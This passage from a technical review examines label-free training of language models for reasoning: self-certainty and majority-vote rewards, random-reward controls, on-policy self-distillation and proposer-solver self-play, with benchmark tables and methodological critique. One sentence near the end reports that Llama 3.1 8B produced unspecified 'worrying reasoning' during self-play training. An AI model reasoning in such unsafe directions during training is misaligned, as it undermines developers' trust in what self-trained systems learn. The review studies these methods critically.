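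The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training, 74.7% after training with the answer key, and 71.1% after training with self-certainty as the reward. Self-certainty therefore produced 95% of the gain that the answer key did. However, the model initially answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of the gain in both runs came from learning to give a proper answer.

TTRL's gains looked even larger. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions themselves, without their answers, so these scores measure how well a model can adapt to a particular exam. Supervised training on the same questions with their answers raised accuracy on MATH-500 along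 almost the same curve. Models trained on one test also improved on the others.

Some of TTRL's gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers within the 3,072-token limit. On the easiest MATH-500 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, while accuracy rose from 26% to 71%. On the hardest questions, accuracy rose only from 22% to 39%. TTRL's single answers also ended up more accurate than the starting model's majority votes, which the theory of voting on separate problems treats as the upper limit. This may be partly because the starting model's votes included rambling or unfinished answers, which made them easier to beat.

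Several models can also check one another. In Peer-Predictive Self-Training, which Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, three small models answer a question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. The last answer, $y_N$, serves as the reference. Every earlier answer $y_i$ to question $x$ gets a score and a weight:

$$s_i=\log p_i(y_N\mid x,y_i)-\log p_i(y_N\mid x),\qquad \alpha_i=\sigma(-s_i/3).$$

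Here $p_i$ is the probability according to the model that wrote $y_i$. The score is high if that answer makes the reference much more probable. Each model then trains on its own answer with weight $\alpha_i$, and the last model trains on $y_N$ with full weight. The order changes between epochs.

After five epochs, average accuracy on three mathematics tests had risen by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, and the generation-verification gap had shrunk by 26–40%. Feng and colleagues say the weights correct models that disagree with the group, but the formula gives an answer with a score of −3 a weight of 0.73 and one with a score of +3 a weight of 0.27. Training on an answer makes it more probable, so the method most strongly reinforces the answers that fit the reference worst. The gains may come mostly from each model's turns in last place. Each model also gets part of its training signal from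 the other two, so the method isn't a closed loop for any single model.

### A closed loop on logic puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), a Google-led study, provides the most informative comparison with true labels. It uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights", then A must be a knight and B a knave. A program can generate any number of these puzzles with their unique solutions, and adding people makes the puzzles harder.

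The main model was Gemma 3 4B, which Google had already trained to follow instructions. One round of self-checking went as follows:

1. The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle.
2. The same model, prompted to act as a critic, judged every solution 16 times.
3. A solution counted as correct if at least 60% of the verdicts approved it and as incorrect if at most 40% did. The rest dropped out.
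4. DPO trained the model on pairs of supposedly correct and incorrect solutions.

The supervised version labeled the answers using the true solutions and was otherwise the same. The researchers trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight.

Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% after one round. It reached 42.2% when the model could revise its solutions after its own feedback, 44.1% after three rounds of self-checking, and 44.8% with a curriculum that moved on to puzzles with four or five people. With true labels the model reached 53.3%, so the best closed loop recovered 62% of the supervised gain.

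The 53.3% comes from a two-stage curriculum, so the one-round methods need a different counterpart:

| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Own verdicts | True labels | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, 2–3 people | 40.7 | 46.6 | 62% |
| One round with feedback and revision, 2–3 people | 42.2 | 46.6 | 72% |
| One round, 2–5 people mixed together | 41.1 | 48.8 | 57% |
| Two stages, 2–3 people and then 4–5 | 44.8 | 53.3 | 62% |

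True labels mattered most in the second stage. A model trained with its own verdicts on the easy puzzles and true labels on the harder ones reached 53.3%, the same as with true labels throughout. With true labels on the easy puzzles and its own verdicts on the harder ones, it reached only 48.0%. Adding a round with true labels after one or two rounds of self-checking also brought the model to about 53%. This suggests that a developer could save the labels for problems at the edge of a model's ability, although this is only one experiment on one kind of puzzle.

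The closed-loop scores are slightly inflated because they come from the best of several approval thresholds, and picking the best threshold or round requires an answer key. In the curriculum's second stage, the other three thresholds gave scores between 40.1% and 43.7%. With the threshold fixed at 60%, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 43.3% and then fell to 42.5% over three rounds.

Results also depended heavily on the model. Gemma 3 12B rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with feedback and revision, compared with 53.6% with true labels. Qi and colleagues describe this as 98.5% of supervised performance, but the model was already at 89% before training. Feedback and revision recovered 87% of the gain from true labels. That gain was only 6.1 points, so a one-point error in the 52.8% score would change the share recovered to 70% or 103%. The comparison used only one round of true labels, which was not the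 best supervised method for the 4B model. The 1B model rose from 7.8% to just 8.4%, compared with 12.5% with true labels, and most thresholds lowered its score.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct achieved a much smaller share of the gain from true labels than Gemma 3 4B did, despite being larger. Its score rose from 17.3% to 19.4% with its own verdicts and to 30.6% with true labels, so its own verdicts produced only 16% of the gain that true labels did. Qi and colleagues take this as confirmation that both model families do worse with their own verdicts than with true labels. The result also means that Gemma's 62% share does not apply to models in general.

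The quality of the verdicts explains part of the difference between the Gemma models. On a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, the 4B model approved 26 correct and 21 incorrect ones before training, and 31 correct and 9 incorrect ones after one round. The 1B model barely distinguished them before training, approving 16 correct and 15 incorrect solutions. Afterwards it approved 18 correct and 11 incorrect ones. One step of feedback turned 27 of 100 solutions by the 4B model from wrong to right, but also turned 12 from right to wrong. For the 1B model, the two numbers were close.

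Self-checking mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already find. Over three rounds, the 4B model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but its chance of giving at least one correct answer in 32 attempts barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. The 32-attempt figure is weak evidence for these puzzles, because a puzzle with five people has only 32 possible solutions, and random guessing would solve it within 32 attempts about 64% of the time. On MATH-500, where answers are harder to guess, the 32-attempt figure also barely changed, staying at about 94%.

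Gains were modest outside the puzzles. Qi and colleagues trained on 20,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems that includes proofs and open scientific questions. Gemma 3 4B improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, and stayed at 89% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 2.5 points on MATH-500 and less than two points on the other mathematics tests. Doubling the data to 40,000 examples added little for Gemma and lowered some scores. Many of the prompts had no checkable answer, so there was no supervised run for comparison, and it is unclear whether the verdicts or the prompts limited the gains.

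### Random and deliberately wrong rewards

A gain without an answer key seems to show that the substitute reward contained useful information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested that assumption with rewards that contained none. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, for 300 steps with each of these:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points | Share of the supervised gain |
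|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 100% |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 | 93% |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 | 83% |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 74% |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 | 47% |

A coin-toss reward recovered 74% of the supervised gain, the same share that self-certainty recovered on this test with Qwen2.5-3B. The models and set-ups differ, so this doesn't show that self-certainty is no better than chance. In a direct comparison by Zhao and colleagues, self-certainty produced stable gains, while random and entropy rewards made the model collapse. But recovering a large share of the supervised gain isn't enough to show that a reward favors correct answers over wrong ones.

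The effect was much weaker for other model families and on newer problems. Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards and sometimes got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5-Math's training data ended, true labels did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models and found that it consistently worked for Qwen but often failed for other families. Zuo and colleagues had reported gains on MATH-500 of 15 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 10 for a Mistral model, so researchers disagree about how widely TTRL works.

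### Why uninformative rewards can raise scores

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a habit of writing Python code that the model learned in pre-training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28%. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models. Code can't explain all of the gains, because rewarding wrong answers still helped on MATH-500 when answers containing Python could not earn a reward.

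It is less clear how random rewards could strengthen any habit, since GRPO's advantages average zero and a good answer is as likely to be punished as rewarded. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that stops an update from rewarding a token further once its probability has grown by more than a set amount, for example 20%. With that limit, a token with probability 0.80 can rise to 0.96 before clipping applies, while one at 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. Random updates might therefore favour what the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, the systematic gain disappeared and separate runs improved or worsened by chance.

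Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. With the same model and similar settings, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Their runs often improved without clipping and could decline with it. They found that clipping makes a model's output less varied, which helps if the model already favours correct answers and hurts if it favours wrong ones.

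They also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. Random rewards raised a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training without clipping became unstable. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models can benefit from random rewards. They support this with a calculation for a group of $G$ answers of which $n_c$ are correct. Compared with true labels, random rewards cost the correct answers an expected

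$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

in total advantage, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. For 16 answers, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But this only explains why random rewards do less damage to a strong model. The correct answers' average advantage is still zero, which gives the model no reason to improve.

A simpler explanation for the Llama result may be that the model learned to finish its answers within the token limit. Chen and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens per answer in their run with clipping. Zuo and colleagues allowed 32,768, and the same distilled model scored 89.6% on MATH-500 before any training. If the model did learn to fit the limit, random rewards recovered part of an ability that the test settings had hidden.

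Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems this way, but none from AIME 2025 or from a test published in May 2025. On this view, random rewards help the model retrieve solutions it has memorised.

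To test this, Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. This is good evidence that uninformative rewards don't teach arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that memorisation caused the MATH-500 gains, because long calculations with many decimals are also a different task, and habits that help with competition problems may not help there.

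Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much worse when they wrapped questions in its chat template, which the base model had never been trained to use. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it had without the template. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the team behind the random-reward experiments, an irrelevant prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

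Such choices make the starting scores uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B started at 41.6% on MATH-500 in Shao and colleagues' experiments and at 60.5% in Zuo and colleagues', a difference larger than many of the gains in this literature. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the claims of seven papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They found that the papers had significantly underreported the scores the models had before training, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

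More recent work has not settled which cause matters most. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the explanations based on clipping, contamination and model strength and calls the question open, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the prompt matters. Its researchers gave a version of OLMo 2 random rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Results differed sharply between the two prompts, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Apparently, even a meaningless question can draw out a useful approach, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

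### What a fair control requires

These explanations can all be partly true, and a sound experiment has to guard against each of them:

- Tune the supervised counterpart as carefully as the model that trains without labels.
- Train another copy with random rewards, and one that earns rewards only for the answer format.
- Measure the starting model with the best prompt and answer length available, and use the same settings after training.
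- Test on questions that a program generates or that people wrote after the model's pre-training.
- Use several model families and repeat each run, because random rewards can raise or lower a score by luck.

With these controls, we can better measure what the intrinsic reward contributes by subtracting the random reward's gain. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the majority vote gained 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than the random reward, while true labels gained 7.7 more than the random reward. The majority vote therefore recovered 74% of the gain from true labels, compared with 93% before the subtraction. Even the 74% is uncertain, because the denominator is only 7.7 points.

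Few of the early results meet all these conditions. TTRL's largest gains came from a Qwen model on tests it had partly memorised. Qi and colleagues come closer. They used freshly generated puzzles, true labels for comparison and two model families, but they report no run in which the preferred solution was picked at random. Such a run would show how much of Gemma's first gain of 9.7 points came from its own verdicts and how much from practice with the puzzle format.

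## Experiments that replace a stronger teacher with the model itself

A reward is one number for a whole answer, so GRPO gives a correct first step and a later mistake the same advantage. On-policy distillation is more precise because it uses a stronger teacher's next-token probabilities as the target at every position in the student's answer. The student therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes, which rarely appear in the teacher's solutions.

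In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with a hint in its prompt, such as a worked solution. Researchers call this hint privileged information. The student's prompt contains only the question, as it will when the model is deployed.

### How the self-teacher works

When the student has written an answer of $T$ tokens, the loss for that answer is

$$\ell=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D\big(P_t^{\text{teacher}}\,\Vert\,P_t^{\text{student}}\big).$$

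Here $P_t^{\text{student}}$ is the student's probability distribution for token $t$, given the question and the answer so far. $P_t^{\text{teacher}}$ is the teacher's, given the privileged information as well. $D$ measures how far apart the two are, usually as a KL divergence. Training lowers the average loss over many questions and answers. This loss does not update the teacher's weights, which may stay fixed at the starting model's values or slowly follow the student's.

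Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, give the example of finding the derivative of $3x^2+2x-5$ at $x=2$. The student's prompt contains only the problem. The teacher's prompt adds the solution, $f'(x)=6x+2$ and so $f'(2)=14$, with a request to solve the problem in its own way. Suppose the student has written "f'(x) =" and gives probability 0.5 to "6" and 0.5 to "3", which is what one gets by forgetting to multiply by the exponent. The teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The loss at this token is

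$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37,$$

and reducing it moves the student towards "6". Where the two agree, as they probably do on the "x" that follows, the loss is close to zero. The teacher never writes an answer. It only computes probabilities for text that already exists, which is much faster than generating it.

The teacher also has the answer, 14, so it may favour writing "14" straight away. A student that learned this habit would guess on new problems. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) calls the objective ill-posed when the teacher's predictions depend on information the student cannot have, and finds that training on this objective can leak that information and make long runs unstable. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, concludes that giving the teacher extra information helps only if the student could reconstruct it unaided.

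### Reference solutions, demonstrations and feedback

Zhao and colleagues used their method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), to train Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with reference solutions, then tested them on three recent competitions. Average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 43.4% for the 1.7B model, from 61.2% to 63.6% for the 4B model and from 61.8% to 64.8% for the 8B model. GRPO with the same answer key reached 37.7%, 62.7% and 64.0%. These are the best scores during training. After a fixed 100 steps, OPSD had improved the 4B model by only 0.2 points.

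OPSD generated far fewer tokens per problem than GRPO, making one attempt of 1,024 tokens where GRPO made eight of up to 16,000 each. It had no stronger model in the training loop, but it still used reference solutions whose reasoning a stronger model had generated.

Some of the teacher's signal doesn't come from the solution. Qwen3 can answer with or without a long visible chain of reasoning, and OPSD uses the reasoning mode for the teacher and the non-reasoning mode for the student. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a solution to a different problem and still measured about half the usual signal on text problems. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested models from 0.6B to 8B and found that OPSD improved reasoning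 only under narrow conditions. Outside those conditions, it made answers longer without improving them, lowered accuracy or made the model collapse.

Expert demonstrations can replace reference solutions when a task has no single right answer. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is the model itself, shown an example response to each prompt. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded in 42% of cases without the demonstration and in all cases with it. Because the demonstration contained the right choice, the teacher's reasoning is more informative than its success rate, and that reasoning was sound in all 50 cases the researchers read. The teacher's KL divergence from the starting model was also about half that of a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

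That closeness seems to protect older abilities. A model that learned three skills in sequence by self-distillation kept the earlier ones, while a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning lost each skill once training on the next began. Self-distillation also taught new facts better than fine-tuning did. After training on material about natural disasters in 2025, the self-distilled model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for the fine-tuned model. On questions that used the facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. These facts had to come from an outside source, in this case Wikipedia, because a closed loop could not have produced them.

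The method needs a model that can make good use of an example. On science questions, it did worse than fine-tuning with the 3B model, but four points better with the 7B model and seven points better with the 14B model. Training took about four times as long as fine-tuning. Some student models also began answers with "Based on the text..." when their prompt contained no text, a harmless case of leakage.

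Feedback from a program requires no expert. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write code, ran it against tests, and put the result in the teacher's prompt, for example a division by zero and the input that caused it. If the same batch contained a correct attempt, they added that too. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, which trains only on whether the tests passed. Training and evaluation apparently used the same 131 questions, with half of the tests held back, so the scores measure progress on those questions more than general programming skill. GRPO had the same advantage, so the comparison is still fair.

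Here too, small models gained little, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse than with GRPO. Results also depended on how closely the teacher followed the student. A teacher that copied the student after every update reached 36.1% at best and eventually diverged. A frozen teacher reached 48.8%, and one that followed the student slowly reached 49.3%.

### Majority answers in place of correct ones

Operations research turns a practical problem, such as planning deliveries, into variables, an objective and constraints. A solver can then find the best solution to this mathematical program, but it can't tell whether the program describes the original problem. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verified Answers*, used solver results to build a substitute for the reference solution. Their method, SOLID, works as follows:

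1. The model writes 24 formulations of a problem, with code for each.
2. The solver runs them, and the program groups those with the same optimal value.
3. One formulation from the largest group becomes the reference.
4. GRPO rewards membership of that group, along with correct format and working code.
5. Formulations outside the group also learn from a self-teacher that reads the reference, but only in the parts where they differ from it.

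On OptMATH, a set of optimisation problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 14.2% in one attempt before training, 19.0% after training with the rewards alone and 24.3% after training with SOLID. On industrial problems, it solved 43.8% with the rewards alone and 43.9% with SOLID. On a third benchmark, single-attempt accuracy rose, but the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 attempts fell from 35.5% to 33.0%.

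A majority reference helped the untrained model much less than a correct one. On the industrial problems, putting a correct reference in the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 41.6% to 49.6%, while a majority reference raised it only to 43.1%. Plain OPSD, applied to the whole answer, peaked early and then declined even with correct references, so wrong references can't be the only cause of its decline.

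Zhu and colleagues describe SOLID as working without verified answers, but selecting its 50,000 training problems required correct answers. They had another model attempt each problem five times and kept those it solved one to three times. A developer with problems without known answers could not select them this way.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes u-OPSD, a method that uses the model's majority answers to human-written mathematics questions. It samples eight answers per question and keeps the question only if at least half agree. It then puts the longest agreeing answer in the teacher's prompt and trains the student on the answers that disagreed. In a sample of 64 questions, 94% passed the threshold, and the majority answer was right for 86.7% of those.

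These are the average scores on five mathematics tests:

| Qwen3 model | Start | Majority-vote reward | OPSD with reference solutions | u-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no visible reasoning | 41.0 | 41.8 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
| 8B, no visible reasoning | 43.6 | 43.5 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| 4B, visible reasoning | 74.9 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| 8B, visible reasoning | 76.1 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 |

In the first row, u-OPSD achieved 160% of the supervised gain. This may not be because the model's own answers teach better than correct ones, since the recipes also differ in other ways. u-OPSD allowed attempts of 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024 and trained only on attempts that lost the vote. The study includes no run that uses u-OPSD's recipe with correct solutions, and it reports no repeated runs.

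The same table suggests that training brought out a small part of an ability the 4B model already had. Its score rose from 41.0% to 49.5%, but it had scored 74.9% before any training when allowed to reason at length. Consistent with this, the written reasoning mattered more than the voted answer. When the teacher was given only the final answer, the 8B model ended below its starting score.

Whether u-OPSD worked depended on small technical choices. The loss above uses the forward KL divergence, which penalises the student most for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. When the two distributions were swapped, the model lost the ability to stop writing, and the share of attempts with a readable final answer fell from 99% to 33%.

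### On-Policy Self-Training: only topic names from outside

*On-Policy Self-Training* (OPST; Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) also removes the human-written questions. It starts from topic names such as "college_mathematics" or "rate, time, and distance word problems". For each topic, the model writes a question, a step-by-step solution and an answer. The student gets only the question, while the teacher also gets the solution and answer as privileged information.

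Two filters then select the questions. In pseudo-verification, the model solves the question again without seeing its earlier solution, then rewords the question and solves that version. Both answers must match the original answer, which removes many badly posed questions. The consensus gate discards a question if the student attempts it several times and gives the proposed answer every time, because the student has little left to learn from it.

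Neither filter checks whether the answer is correct. A mistake that the student makes every time fails the consensus gate and does no harm. A mistake is harmful if the model repeats it when sampled with low randomness, but the student avoids it in some of its more varied attempts. Such a mistake passes both filters, and training then pushes the student towards the wrong answer.

The teacher's weights $\phi$ are a moving average of the student's weights $\theta$:

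$$\phi_k=(1-\beta)\,\phi_{k-1}+\beta\,\theta_k.$$

With $\beta=0.05$, the average covers roughly the last 20 updates, so one bad batch hardly changes the targets. The 2B version of Google's Gemma 4 improved from 37.5% to 47.7% with this setting on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. It reached 38.1% with no averaging and 45.2% with much slower averaging ($\beta=0.01$). Sick and colleagues also use the averaged teacher as the finished model, because the student scored 1.8 points lower.

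The table gives average scores on MMLU, GPQA and HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations. The rows with visible reasoning also include GSM8K.

| Gemma 4 model | Start | u-OPSD (human questions) | OPST | OPSD (human questions and answers) | Share recovered by OPST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, no visible reasoning | 38.3 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 46.6 | 88% |
| 4B, no visible reasoning | 46.1 | 49.8 | 52.2 | 54.3 | 74% |
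| 2B, visible reasoning | 58.4 | 61.4 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 105% |
| 4B, visible reasoning | 71.3 | 73.2 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 118% |

OPST gained 7.3 points in the first row, against 8.3 with human questions and answers. It also beat R-Zero, a self-play method that gained 3.5. The standard deviation of OPST's average over three runs on the 2B model was at most 0.4 points, so chance doesn't explain the gains. OPST fell further behind on GSM8K, where supervision helped the 2B model most. It gained 8.2 points there, 65% of the 12.6 that supervised OPSD gained. OPST's lead in the third row depends heavily on GPQA, where 2.5 points are about five questions.

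Unlike most studies of self-supervision, this one includes something close to a control for practice alone. The 2B model gained 10.2 points on MMLU with OPST, 3.1 when the teacher had no privileged information, and 2.7 when the teacher read the solution to a different question. Subtracting 3.1 points from both the OPST gain and the supervised gain lowers OPST's share of the supervised gain from 84% to 79%. As with u-OPSD, the model could already do far better by reasoning at length, and scored 69.9% on MMLU that way before training.

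How the model used its own answers made a large difference. On the same generated data, the 2B model without visible reasoning averaged 40.0% when it imitated the answers, 39.3% when GRPO rewarded agreement with them, and 45.6% when the teacher read them. A test of the effect of errors switched off both filters and replaced 75% of the candidate answers with wrong ones. OPST's MMLU score fell by 1.9 points, to 40.8%, while the score for imitation fell by 5.7 points, to below that of the starting model.

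That final 40.8% is almost the same as the 40.6% the model reached without privileged information, although the 40.6% run kept the filters. The mostly wrong answers apparently gave the teacher little useful information and did little harm. Deliberately inserted errors are also less likely to mislead the model than its own mistakes, which it judges plausible.

The choice of training topics also affected how abilities outside those topics changed. One 2B model trained on the topics of MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K together gained 7.6 points on those tests, nearly as much as three separate models, but its MATH-500 score fell 4.9 points, from 56.5% to 51.6%. Without the GSM8K topics, the MATH-500 loss grew to 8.5 points. Without the HellaSwag topics, the score rose by 7.6 points instead. A developer without labelled tests would not notice these changes.

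Sick and colleagues acknowledge that OPST can only amplify knowledge the model already has, that consistent errors still enter training, that people chose the topics, and that they tested only small models. The topics were also close to the tests, with names taken from a benchmark's category labels where it had them, and the prompts asked for four-option questions in the benchmark's style. MMLU accuracy peaked at 47.7% after seven rounds and fell to 46.2% after twelve, and the researchers list a way to decide when to stop without labels as future work. OPST also worked on another model family, raising Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 66.7% to 72.7%.

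### Comparisons with a stronger teacher

OPST's supervised counterpart was trained on human questions and answers, and it might have learned more from a strong model. Several studies compare self-distillation to training with a larger model's help, but in all of them the self-distilled model also had outside information.

Radevski and colleagues trained 4B Qwen models with a self-teacher that read either the student's own correct solutions or solutions by an expert, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and kept everything else the same. With the student's own solutions, average accuracy rose by 0.8 points on text problems and 1.0 on problems with images. With the expert's solutions, it rose by 2.0 and 3.7 points. The gains from the student's own solutions were 43% and 28% as large as those from the expert's, and selecting the student's correct solutions still required an answer key.

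The source of the solution mattered much more than whether it was right. Wrong expert solutions gave the same gain as correct ones on text problems, and a gain of 3.0 points on image problems. These wrong solutions were probably almost right, because the experiment used only problems that the expert also solved at least once. The largest improvements, of 11 to 12 points, were on image problems that the expert could solve and the student could not. A model that reads only its own work can't learn better methods from an expert in this way.

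Reading a strong model's solution can work better than matching its probabilities. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning*, compared the two with Qwen3-32B as the stronger model:

| Student | Start | On-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B | Self-teacher reading Qwen3-32B's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.8 | 13.1 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.8 | 38.6 | 38.6 |
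| Qwen3-4B | 59.2 | 60.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 44.4 | 42.2 | 45.8 |

The self-taught students also learned from an answer checker, which ordinary distillation didn't use. No run used the checker alone, so the advantage may come partly from true labels. Chen and colleagues also tried solutions from GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model. These worked better than Qwen3-32B's for two of the four students and worse for the other two. Luna returned only short final responses, about 250 tokens against 4,000, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well students would learn from its full reasoning. Providers' restrictions on access make that hard to test.

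A strong teacher can do harm if it reasons too differently from the student. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, Ma (2026) trained copies of one student with different teachers and compared their scores on 172 programming problems. The best teacher was the student's "future self", a copy improved by reinforcement learning. It raised the average score from 7.10 to 13.55 on a 100-point scale, while students taught by two stronger models fell below 4. On competition mathematics, the student taught by its future self finished 7.0 points ahead of one taught by a stronger 32B model. Self-distillation has the advantage of a teacher close to the student, but this teacher was stronger than the student only because of reinforcement learning.

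## Self-play experiments in which a model writes its own tasks

Programs that played Go against themselves reached superhuman strength because fixed rules decided who won, so every game ended with a reliable reward. Most language tasks have no such rules, and a question that a model invents may have no right answer.

In OPST, a model wrote its own questions, but people chose the topics and the model got no reward for writing better ones. Self-play also trains the question writer, so that the questions become harder as the model improves.

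### The proposer-solver loop

Most of these systems use two copies of a model, or one model with two prompts. One role, the proposer, writes tasks and the other, the solver, attempts them:

1. The proposer writes a task.
2. A checker determines the right answer or rejects the task.
3. The solver attempts the task several times. The share of attempts that match the answer is the solve rate, $p$.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the solver for matching the answer and the proposer for tasks of suitable difficulty.

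The proposer's reward determines which tasks count as suitable, based on the solver's estimated success rate, $p$. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used $1-p$, but gave no reward when the solver always failed or always succeeded. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used $1-2\,|p-\tfrac12|$.

| Solve rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
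| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero favours the hardest tasks that the solver sometimes solves, and R-Zero favours those it solves half the time. In practice the difference is smaller than the formulas suggest, because the solve rate $p$ is estimated from a few attempts, and the solver usually fails every attempt at a very hard task, which then earns no reward. With eight attempts per task, Absolute Zero's average reward is highest for tasks with a true solve rate of about 26%.

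The solve rate also means something different in each system. Absolute Zero counts answers that a program has found correct, while R-Zero counts answers that match the solver's own majority answer. A reward of $1-p$ would be dangerous in R-Zero because it would give the highest reward to questions on which the solver's answers vary most, and nonsense questions can also produce widely varying answers.

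### Tasks that a program or a game can check

In Absolute Zero, every task involves a short Python program, an input and an output. Suppose the program adds up the digits of a number. The solver may have to work out the output for 482, which is 14, or find any input that gives 14, such as 95. In a third kind of task, it has to write the program from a description and some examples of inputs and outputs, and the program must also work on hidden examples. A Python interpreter computes the true outputs and checks the solver's answers. It also rejects proposed programs that crash or give different results when run twice.

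Zhao and colleagues used a self-play method called Absolute Zero to train Qwen2.5-7B and its programming version, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder. The average of the coding and mathematics benchmark scores, with each subject weighted equally, rose from 39.8 to 46.8 for the plain model and from 40.2 to 50.4 for the coder. The researchers report that self-play beat training on curated data, because the coder outscored the best earlier model, which was trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems and scored 48.6. But that earlier model started from the plain version of Qwen2.5-7B. When Absolute Zero started from the same version, its gain was 80% as large. Its score was slightly higher than the 46.3 of another model trained on 8,500 curated problems.

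Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points from self-play, 71% of the 4.5 points it gained from curated data. It also produced some worrying reasoning during training. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points for the 3B coder, 10.2 for the 7B and 13.2 for the 14B. Absolute Zero has no separate rounds because it updates the model as both task writer and solver at every step. On tasks like those in training, the 7B and 14B coders were still improving after 200 steps, while the 3B coder had levelled off.

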